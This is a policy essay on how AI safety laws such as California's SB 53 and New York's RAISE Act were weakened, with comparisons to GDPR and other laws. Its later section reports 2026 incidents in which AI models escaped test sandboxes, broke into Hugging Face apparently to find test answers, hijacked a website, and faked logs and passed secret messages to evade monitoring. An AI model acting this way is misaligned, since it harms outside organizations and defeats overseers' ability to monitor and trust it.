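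A damaged reputation can cost a company far more than a fine, depending on who was harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through all legal penalties. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no such loss for polluters in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). A likely explanation is that investors and customers punish a company only when they are the ones harmed.

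AI catastrophes would mostly harm strangers, which suggests that companies' concern for their reputations will protect the public less than they claim. The comparison isn't exact, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its own systems has a selfish reason to care whether the agent obeys instructions.

Companies also risk lawsuits under older laws. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other claims intact. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

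According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. He cited 80 known incidents in a statement reported by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the court counts each incident as one violation, the total is $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misled person as a violation, and on that basis a million misled customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

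Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Taking away profits can't deter a company on its own unless the company is certain to be caught, because a company with a 30% chance of losing an illegal profit still gains on average.

An attorney general can compare the statements in any published framework with what the company did, and bring a claim if its promises were deceptive. This gives New York's disclosure rules more force than the $1 million fine alone would. But a company can lower that risk by promising less, and in the frameworks Zhu studied, companies had weakened or dropped promises far more often than they had strengthened them.

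## GDPR and other technology laws as a comparison group

To predict how much a new AI bill will be weakened, a forecaster can start with what happened to a group of similar past laws, called a reference class. If 8 of 10 comparable bills ended up weaker than their first drafts, a reasonable starting estimate is that the next one has about an 80% chance of being weakened. The forecaster then adjusts this estimate for anything unusual about the new bill, such as a governor's veto threat.

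The comparison group comes first because people who know a bill well tend to overestimate how much its special features matter. A sponsor can usually give good reasons why the bill will survive intact, but so could the sponsors of the earlier bills.

The frontier AI laws are a poor reference class on their own because there are few of them and they influenced one another. Wiener introduced SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, and New York then copied much of SB 53. Older technology laws provide more independent evidence.

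### GDPR's maximum fine

The best-documented case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls how organizations use personal data. The Commission published its proposal in January 2012, but an earlier draft had leaked the month before. Kuner (2012) identifies the leaked text as version 56, dated 29 November 2011, so even the earliest public version came late in the Commission's drafting. The leaked draft allowed fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover (Franklin, 2011, *EC’s data protection draft sheds light on ‘right to be forgotten’, fines*).

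| Version | Maximum fine | Final percentage relative to this version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, November 2011 | 5% of turnover | 80% |
| Commission, January 2012 | €1 million or 2% | 200% |
| Parliament, March 2014 | €100 million or 5% | 80% |
| Council, June 2015 | €1 million or 2% | 200% |
| Final law, April 2016 | €20 million or 4% | 100% |

The largest cut to the fine, from 5% to 2%, happened inside the Commission before it published its proposal. Legislators then doubled the fine to 4%, so a researcher who starts from the published proposal will find an increase, even though the final figure is a fifth lower than the one in the leaked draft.

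For small companies, the fixed sum matters more than the percentage. The final law's fixed sum is twenty times the Commission's and a fifth of Parliament's. The final law also sets a lower maximum fine of €10 million or 2% for some violations, including failures to report a data breach. The 2% is the same as in the Commission's proposal.

The leaked draft also had an article restricting foreign courts' access to Europeans' data, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, praised in its *Brief overview of the leaked EU Data Protection Regulation* (2011). The January proposal had no such article. Parliament added a similar one after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting data held by American technology companies, and it remains in the final law as Article 48. Hildén's *The Politics of Datafication* (2019) compares the official versions,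 so it treats the article as new.

### Four other provisions

The 1995 directive that GDPR replaced required consent to be "unambiguous", and some companies treated continued use of a service as meeting that standard. Companies could also process data without consent if they had "legitimate interests" that outweighed the person's rights. The directive did not require companies to appoint a data protection officer to check that they obeyed the law, and it had no general requirement to report data breaches.

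| Subject | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit | Explicit, and as easy to withdraw as to give | Unambiguous, but explicit for sensitive data | Unambiguous and active, but explicit for sensitive data |
| Legitimate interests | The company's own | Also those of third parties | Also those of third parties | Also those of third parties |
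| Data protection officer | Mainly companies with 250 or more employees | Mainly companies processing data on over 5,000 people | Optional unless another law requires one | Companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
| Telling the regulator about a breach | Always, within 24 hours | Always, without undue delay | If the risk is high, within 72 hours | Unless a risk is unlikely, within 72 hours |

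Compared with the Commission's proposal, the final GDPR is weaker on consent, legitimate interests and breach notices, but its fine is higher. The change to the rule on data protection officers is mixed, because a small data broker now needs one while a large manufacturer may not. Compared with the 1995 directive, four of these five provisions are stronger, and the rule on legitimate interests is about as strong.

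The consent rule lost the word "explicit" and also a provision in the Commission's text that made consent invalid where there was a clear imbalance of power, for example between an employer and an employee. Parliament deleted this provision, and the Council moved a weaker version of it to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but can't add duties. Hildén notes that AmCham, which represents American companies in the EU, had asked for the deletion.

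The change to breach notices is more plausibly a repair. Microsoft, Nokia, the BBC and a British employers' group argued in 2011 that people who received too many warnings would ignore the serious ones. Hildén replies that if breaches are common enough to numb people, the larger problem is poor security. His reply doesn't show that more warnings would help, but the 2011 argument applies mainly to warnings sent to the public. It is a weaker reason to let a company decide that a breach is too minor to report to the regulator.

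### How LobbyPlag traced the amendments

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that amendments tabled in Parliament closely resembled papers by Amazon, eBay and other lobbyists, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. Schrems, Marco Maas and other activists then created LobbyPlag, a website that compared leaked lobby papers with the amendments word by word.

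They recorded the insertions and deletions in each article separately. Comparing whole documents would find many matches that aren't evidence of copying from lobbyists, because lobby papers and amendments both quote the Commission's text. The Daily Dot reported 64 passages in the amendments that were identical to lobbyists' wording. According to a Privacy International report covered by EUobserver, more than 25% of the content of the British member Malcolm Harbour's amendments came directly from lobby papers.

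Copying is a poor measure of weakening because privacy groups also supplied wording. Hildén found that Green and Pirate members had copied extensively from EDRi and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. Copying also may not show that a member agreed with the text. Maas told The Independent that one German member who had weakened a provision had no idea where the wording came from.

LobbyPlag rated the direction of over 3,100 amendments. It classed 1,263 (40%) as weakening privacy, 943 (30%) as strengthening it and 953 (30%) as neutral, a much more even split than you would expect from the stories about copying. The coders were privacy activists, so it would be useful to see whether lawyers for the other side agreed with their ratings.

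These figures also describe what members proposed, not what Parliament adopted. Hildén used plagiarism software to compare the adopted amendments with the leaked lobby papers. The closest match was 16%, with EDRi's paper. AmCham's matched by 12%, but most of this was ordinary terminology, and he found only one passage similar enough to call plagiarism. The method couldn't detect deletions, so the results wouldn't show whether a lobbyist had persuaded Parliament to remove a duty.

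### What the lobbying changed

Lobbyists had more success getting their concepts adopted than their exact wording. One such concept was a separate category for "pseudonymous" data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Five members on two committees proposed a definition identical to AmCham's. Open Rights Group objected in *Data Protection Regulation* that lighter rules for such data would greatly weaken protection, because companies can often identify people by combining data from several sources. Parliament's text included the category, but under the final law pseudonymous data are still personal data.

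AmCham and other business groups wanted companies' duties to depend on how risky their use of data was. The Council built much of its text around this idea, and it survived into the final GDPR, which is why companies don't have to report every breach.

Parliament's position became stricter after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Studies by Rossi and by Kalyanpur and Newman, which Hildén reviews, found that members had been weakening the proposal before then, and that privacy campaigners used the scandal to push for stronger rules. Moulonguet gives more weight to the civil liberties committee, which was in charge of the proposal, and to its rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green and privacy activist who led the drafting. The two explanations are compatible, since campaigners can make more use of a scandal when an ally is drafting the text.

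The Council was less affected. Hildén found that its wording usually won where it disagreed with Parliament, and he considers its draft closer to what business wanted. But the draft did not give global companies the single set of EU rules they had hoped for. EDRi counted 48 exceptions for national governments in it.

It is hard to show that lobbying caused the Council's position. Bits of Freedom obtained lobbyists' letters to the Dutch government and found that the government's views were often similar to the lobbyists', but acknowledged that officials might have held those views before the letters arrived.

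### The Tobacco Products Directive

Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, measured whether an EU law moved towards the industry as it passed. They used Wordscores, which relies on word frequencies, as Wordfish does, but starts from texts that the researchers have scored themselves. They gave eight tobacco industry texts a score of 0 and five texts from health organizations a score of 1. The program then calculated a score for each word, and from these a score for each EU document:

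word score = Σ P(r | w) × A(r)

document score = Σ F(w) × word score

Here *A(r)* is the score assigned to reference text *r*, and *P(r | w)* is the probability that someone who reads word *w* in one of the reference texts is reading text *r*. *F(w)* is the share of the new document's words that are *w*.

For example, words beginning with "econom" made up 0.14% of the industry texts on average and 0.05% of the health texts. The word score is therefore about:

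(5 × 0.05) / (5 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.14) = 0.18

The same calculation gives "health" a score of 0.55. A document's score moves towards 0 if it uses many words like "economy" and towards 1 if it uses many words like "health".

| EU document | Raw score | Rescaled score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper, 2010 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Commission proposal, 2012 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
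| Final directive, 2014 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

Raw scores bunch together because all the documents share many ordinary words, so Costa and colleagues rescaled the scores to spread them out. They concluded that the law had shifted significantly towards the industry, first inside the Commission and then in Parliament and the Council. Other ways of choosing the reference texts and rescaling the scores gave similar results.

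The policy changes they list support this conclusion. The Commission dropped plain packaging and limits on shop displays. Parliament and the Council then reduced the size of picture warnings from 75% of the pack to 65%, rejected a ban on slim cigarettes and delayed a ban on menthol flavouring by five years.

The scores are weaker evidence. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty in counting words, not the possibility that the words mean something else. A consultation paper discusses options, while a directive must also define terms and assign duties. Words beginning with "econom" rose from none in the consultation paper to 0.25% of the final directive, a higher share than in the industry's own texts. Some of that rise may come from "economic operators", the directive's term for companies that must record the movement of cigarette packs, so a stricter duty on the industry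 could make the law score as closer to the industry's position.

The ratio of the two scores (0.40/0.52, or 77%) also doesn't measure how much of its protection the directive kept, because a text that scores 0 uses words as the tobacco industry does but may still protect people. The final directive was stricter than the law it replaced, which had required much smaller warnings, but weaker than what the Commission had first considered.

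### US rules under White House review

The tobacco study covers one famous fight, but Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, began with all 1,526 final rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. By the time of this review, an agency has already answered public comments and written what it hopes will be the final text. Companies and other groups can still ask to meet with the office.

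Lobbyists targeted only 126 rules, or 8%. Because these rules may have been unusual from the start, Haeder and Yackee first modelled which rules attracted lobbying. They then took the 119 lobbied rules with enough data and used software to compare the text each agency submitted with the text it published.

On average, 18.4% of a rule's text changed. The median was 11%, because a few heavily changed rules raised the average. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. For example, after drug companies lobbied on a rule about asthma inhalers, the agency gave one widely used drug another year on the market.

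Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect when only public interest groups attended meetings. The estimate for these groups was larger, at 5 points per meeting, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11. According to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so the study can't show whether the White House ignored them when they did.

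Haeder and Yackee measured how much rules changed and, in a separate check, how important the changes were. They didn't measure the direction of change, so their study doesn't show how often rules became weaker. They present the link between lobbying and change as an association that may not be causal. But their method misses any influence lobbyists had at earlier stages, so it probably understates lobbyists' total influence.

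### Texas, Colorado and Connecticut

Three state bills on AI discrimination are closer in subject to the frontier AI laws. They cover systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

Texas weakened its AI bill by replacing it with a new one. Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and businesses that used such systems to assess their impact. In March 2025 he filed HB 149, which became law that June. It bans some harmful uses, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Someone who compares only the versions of HB 149 will miss nearly all of this weakening, because it happened when HB 149 replaced HB 1709.

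Colorado's SB 24-205 went from introduction to final passage in four weeks in the spring of 2024. Legislators dropped duties for developers of general-purpose models and a requirement to label AI-generated content. They kept the core of the bill, a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. (Colorado has since replaced the law.)

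Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2024 and, in a narrower form, in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed it, and both times the House adjourned without voting on it. The concessions in the 2025 version therefore did not get any of its protections enacted that year.

### What rate the group supports

Connecticut enacted neither version, which leaves four laws. The tobacco directive and the Texas and Colorado laws are all weaker than their earliest public versions. Whether GDPR was weakened is arguable, because it lost more provisions than it gained but its fine is twice what the Commission proposed.

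Four losses out of four would suggest a rate of 100%, which is plainly too confident for such a small group. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. If *k* of *n* laws were weakened, the estimate for the next one is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 83% if GDPR counts as weakened and 67% if it doesn't.

The comparison group leaves out laws that grew stronger. The final text of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, allows fines of up to 20% of turnover for repeat violations, twice the maximum in the Commission's proposal. The Digital Services Act gained a ban on using children's personal data to target them with advertising. A researcher might easily leave out these two laws, but counting both as strengthened lowers the estimate by about 20 percentage points, to between 50% and 63%, depending on how GDPR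 is classified.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Texas's law hardly changed if the baseline is HB 149. The baseline for the tobacco directive is a consultation paper, which included options that the Commission never formally proposed, while the baseline for Colorado's law is a complete bill. Combining these cases in one rate counts an option dropped from a consultation paper the same as a duty deleted from a bill.

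Researchers also tend to study laws that were famously contested. Suppose that 20 of 100 technology laws attract heavy lobbying and 80% of those are weakened, compared with 30% of the other 80. A study of only the heavily lobbied laws would report a rate of 80%, although the rate for all 100 is 40%. For a bill on frontier AI, the higher figure would be the better guide, because such a bill will almost certainly attract heavy lobbying. A more serious error is to choose laws because they are known to have been weakened. Haeder and Yackee avoided this by starting with every rule in a fixed period, and a study of AI bills could do the same with every bill filed in one year.

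A bill can also fail after its sponsors make concessions, as SB 1047 did when it was vetoed. The four laws can help estimate how much a bill will be weakened if it passes, but a forecaster needs a separate estimate of whether it will pass.

The three state bills are not independent either, because their sponsors worked from similar models and faced many of the same opponents. Treating them as three separate cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

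Two in three seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a contested technology bill will end up weaker overall than its first published draft, though anything between one half and five sixths would be defensible. The comparison group doesn't support a similar estimate of how much protection the final law keeps. Survival rates for proposed federal rules can't supply one, because they count provisions without weighing them, and agencies don't need votes to pass a rule.

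The same studies suggest that the expected loss should be lower when a sympathetic legislator is in charge of the text or a scandal has made the problem visible, and higher when only industry is represented or the executive has already objected. A forecaster should adjust for these factors cautiously, because the evidence for each comes from only a few cases or from correlations.

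## How much protection the weakened laws still give

One way to judge what a bill lost between two drafts is to work out what each draft would have required in a real event. Several suitable events occurred in 2026, when AI models escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into other organizations' systems. California's SB 53 was already in force, but New York's RAISE Act was not, so the New York results are hypothetical.

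### Four incidents

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, is the best-documented case. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

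A day before that statement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic also said in July that its Claude models had escaped tests and broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The public learned of the fourth incident from journalists. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking in September, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

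| | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | |
| Hugging Face | Probably reportable | Arguable, but the state says no | Almost certainly reportable | Arguable | Its role, days after Hugging Face announced the attack |
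| GitHub post | Only if the model deceived OpenAI | Unlikely | Probably reportable | Unlikely | The escape, in July |
| Three organizations | Probably, if the breaches damaged property | Unlikely | Probably reportable | Unlikely | The breaches, in July |
| German website | Probably reportable | Unlikely | Probably reportable | Unlikely | Nothing known before September |

Only one of the sixteen verdicts comes from an official. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The other fifteen are readings made for this comparison, and no court has tested them. They rely on the bill texts and, for New York's June version, on lawyers' summaries in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and the National Law Review.

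### Why the verdicts differ

The July text of SB 53 required a report when a company lost control of a model and this damaged property, including intangible property. A hijacked website fits that description well. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because OpenAI could argue that an intruder who reads a database without changing it hasn't damaged anything.

But the July text also covered any model that used deception to get around its developer's monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to elicit deception. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

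Legislators then removed property damage from the clause on loss of control. They also limited the clause on deception to cases that show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Since nobody is known to have been hurt, the deception clause was the only part of the enacted law that could plausibly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

I think there was a fair case for a report. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer among the dangers that can amount to catastrophic risk. Agents that fake their logs while attacking another company are decent evidence that this danger has grown. OpenAI could reply that the attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that nothing showed it could have caused that much harm.

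Snow gave his answer before METR published its findings in late August. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't explain why faked logs fall outside the clause on deception.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, excludes incidents during safety evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. Both KQED and Mission Local describe the exclusion without those limits. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so if the escaped models had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it.

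New York's June text would have covered the most, because it had clauses on unrequested autonomous behavior and failed controls, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only inside the test.

The March 2026 replacement uses California's narrower definitions. It also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as the law firm Wiley notes. A company could therefore argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased model it tests in California. The state could still widen the duty through its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad.

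### What a report would have changed

For the Hugging Face attack, the loss was smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI publicly described its role within days, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement. A confidential report due within 15 days would have added little.

A report about earlier warning signs could have been much more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and its agents gained unauthorized access to the internet sometime between June and July. Under New York's June text, the 72-hour reporting period began when a company learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI knew some weeks before the attack that its controls had failed, officials would have had a warning while the attack could still be prevented.

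The published investigation can't settle what OpenAI knew. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that it is still an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when.

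The loss is clearest for the German website. If OpenAI noticed the hijacking soon after it happened, the July text would have required it to report the incident to the attorney general by mid-June, almost three months before the Reuters article and about a month before the Hugging Face attack. State officials could then have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 contains no emergency powers for an imminent catastrophe. The bill's July text had none either, so an early report would have helped mainly by letting officials warn others, press the company or go to court under other laws.

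These four incidents are also a biased sample, because the table can't include any that a company kept quiet and no journalist found. In three of the four, the company disclosed its own role voluntarily, but that share may overstate how reliable voluntary disclosure is. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had admitted to containment failures. By September, Meta had disclosed one too. KQED points out that the other companies' silence doesn't show that nothing happened to them.

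Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible, since the bill had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Calvin suggests that its mandatory audits could also have helped to prevent such losses of control. That is less plausible for this attack, because the audits were due to start only in 2026 and the first ones might not have been finished by July. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

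### SB 53 since January 2026

The law's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The companies publish frameworks, and Zhu's collection includes five revisions made since then, with published accounts of the changes. Much less is known about the duties that companies fulfil in private. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 1 January 2027.

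Outsiders also can't tell whether companies have sent their confidential summaries of risks from internal use of models, or whether those summaries are any good. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* repeats the default schedule of one summary every three months. On that schedule, a company with assessments to report would have sent three by the end of September.

Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who helps oversee the law as chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. A year without reports could mean that the companies were safe, that they were hiding incidents, or that the definition is too narrow to cover anything. After this summer, the narrow definition seems the most likely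 explanation.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The suit, the most prominent enforcement case so far, relies on older nuisance and deception laws rather than SB 53.

The only serious public accusation under SB 53 itself has been against OpenAI. The company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its latest models without doing so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

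If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken the law in one of two ways. Doing the assessments but keeping them private would probably violate the duty to publish summaries of them. Skipping assessments the company had promised would violate the duty to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek a fine for either violation.

### Are the companies' promises binding now?

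The best argument that the enacted law keeps most of its value is that it turned voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly bad publicity. Now it can be accused of breaking the law, as in the Midas Project's complaint.

The weakness in this argument is that each company writes the promises it must keep. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against a set of principles for AI governance and concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", without evidence that a company's methods work. The analysis also found that SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance because of its release ban, audits and regulatory board.

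The Stanford analysis is right about the text, but this kind of score can't measure how companies behave. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also slightly understates the law, since a company must comply with the framework it publishes. But it can still drop an inconvenient promise if it publishes a justification.

KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. This fits Zhu's finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken or remove them. I know of no public evidence that SB 53 has slowed this trend. The law may even encourage it, because a vague promise is now legally safer than a precise one.

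The ban on false statements has a similar limit. It discourages lying, but a company that says little has little to lie about.

### Whistleblowers

The protection for employees may be the strongest part of the enacted law for the people it covers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if they win.

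Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's directors see the reports at least every quarter, unless a report accuses them. This makes it harder for senior people to claim that nobody told them.

The enacted text covers fewer people than the July text did, and it protects fewer kinds of report. Under the July text, an employee only had to reasonably believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now the danger must also be "specific and substantial", unless the employee is reporting a violation of the law. An engineer who has noticed a worrying pattern but can't yet say what it will lead to may fail this test, although such early reports are probably the most useful ones.

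Nobody can say yet how often employees use these channels. The attorney general's first summary of their reports is due in 2027. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, so many people in the industry are willing to complain, but reporting an employer alone is much riskier than signing a letter with a thousand others.

### Evidence for later rules

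Some of the law's defenders value it more for the evidence it will produce than for the harm it prevents now. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the same case in more detail. It argues that AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to produce evidence is meant to ease this dilemma.

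The Carnegie report isn't a neutral assessment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the expert report that SB 53 followed, one co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another works at Anthropic. The report is still fairly candid about the law's gaps, and says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 has done badly so far by this standard. Almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators given access on OpenAI's terms. Under the enacted definition, the law required none of these disclosures. If a disclosure law is meant to produce evidence, a definition that leaves out the most informative event of the year is a serious defect. OpenAI itself has since asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct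 that could get past another company's security.

The confidential summaries may be more valuable because they cover risks from models that a company uses internally, which outsiders have almost no other way to study. But the law lets companies send only summaries of their assessments, and gives the office no power of its own to demand the full documents.

### What companies would have done without a law

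Both sides of this argument tend to confuse the strength of a law with what it adds. A clear and enforceable duty may change very little if most companies already do what it requires. In the opening section of SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks as standard practice, and it justified the law by saying that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

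The retained value of a law can be adjusted for this by subtracting what companies would do anyway:

Share of added protection kept = (F − v) / (B − v)

*B* is the risk reduction under the earlier draft, *F* is the reduction under the final law, and *v* is the reduction companies would achieve with no law. The numbers below are invented for a case where the earlier draft had fixed standards, as SB 1047 partly did with its release ban.

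| Situation | *v* | *B* | *F* | Share of total protection kept | Share of added protection kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are careful anyway | 30 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 20% |
| Companies become careless, but the final law holds them to their old standards | 10 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 73% |
| Companies become careless and rewrite their promises | 10 | 40 | 15 | 38% | 17% |

In the first row, the final law adds just 2 points of protection, where the earlier draft would have added 10. Total protection is still 80% of what it would have been under the draft, because 30 of the 32 points would exist without any law.

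The second row shows how a weak law can become valuable. If competition makes companies careless, a law that holds them to their old standards gives a lot of protection. People seem to mean this when they call SB 53 a floor. The third row is closer to how SB 53 works, because the law enforces whatever a company currently promises, and protection falls when the company lowers its promises. Some protection remains, since the company must still publish something, explain its changes and avoid lying.

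The duty to publish a framework probably adds little protection at a company that has had one for years, and more at a newcomer that would rather not write one. The confidential summaries may add more than their low profile suggests, because a company otherwise has little reason to tell a state office bad news about its internal systems.

The duty to report incidents should have added the most, because a company gains least from disclosing an incident that nobody else knows about. The July text would probably have required a report on the German website, but the enacted text probably didn't. Judging by the evidence from 2026, SB 53 kept some of the July text's power to hold companies to their word, but very little of its power to give early warning.

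## Whether weak first laws lead to stronger ones

The value of a weak law such as SB 53 depends both on its provisions and on whether it makes a stricter law easier or harder to pass later.

People who accept a weak bill often call it a first step toward stronger ones. According to this stepping-stone hypothesis, the first law assigns an agency to monitor the industry, and the agency's staff collect data and learn what to ask for. Companies would also hire compliance staff, so the next duty would cost them less, and auditors and safety specialists would gain a professional interest in further rules.

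According to the blocking hypothesis, a weak first law makes stronger ones less likely because legislators and journalists move on to other subjects once it passes. Companies that fought any law can then defend the existing one as sufficient, and legislators elsewhere copy the text, including its gaps, because it has already survived a political fight.

### Sequencing and symbolic laws

Climate researchers call the stepping-stone mechanism policy sequencing. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), the report behind their 2018 article *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, describes how the effects of an early policy can remove a barrier to a stricter one. It lists four kinds of barrier: cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and free riding, where one place's efforts fail because polluters can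 move somewhere with laxer rules.

In their model, the lowest limit determines how strict a law can be. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, voters would accept a law of 60, but compliance costs limit it to 30 and the regulator could manage only 45. If the first law makes compliance much cheaper, the strictest possible law rises from 30 to 45, the most the regulator could manage. A weak law that helps companies learn to comply but gives the state no staff may therefore lead to one that is only slightly stricter.

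Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that early climate policy should mainly build groups that will support later policy, because few such groups exist at the start and opponents are already powerful. By this standard, dropping audits from SB 53 weakened the bill and also lost potential supporters of later laws, namely the firms that would have earned their income from auditing.

In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found that policies consistently followed sequences leading towards carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. This is better evidence than a single success story, but a consistent order doesn't prove that the early policies helped bring about the later ones. Governments that pass the easiest laws first would produce a similar pattern.

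Pahle and colleagues set a stricter test. A researcher has to identify the barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They also warn that a flawed early policy can lock a government into a bad path, and that the government needs monitoring to learn enough to leave it.

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of how a law can block a better one. He argued that many regulatory laws reassure a worried but unorganized public while organized businesses keep most of what they want. People then stop demanding action because they believe the government has acted.

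The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related danger in *Working Law* (2016). Companies respond to vague employment laws by creating policies and offices that look like compliance, and judges come to accept these as evidence that a company obeyed the law. If courts similarly accepted AI developers' own safety frameworks as evidence of compliance, the industry's practices would gradually define its legal duties.

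### Air pollution, 1963 to 1970

American air pollution law is the best-known case of a weak law that grew strong. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mainly gave money to state and local programs and let federal officials act against pollution that crossed state lines. Federal officials took only one polluter to court under it, a Maryland rendering plant whose smell drifted into Delaware. A 1965 law added federal emission limits for new cars. The Air Quality Act of 1967 required federal officials to publish the scientific evidence on each major pollutant but left the states to set the standards.

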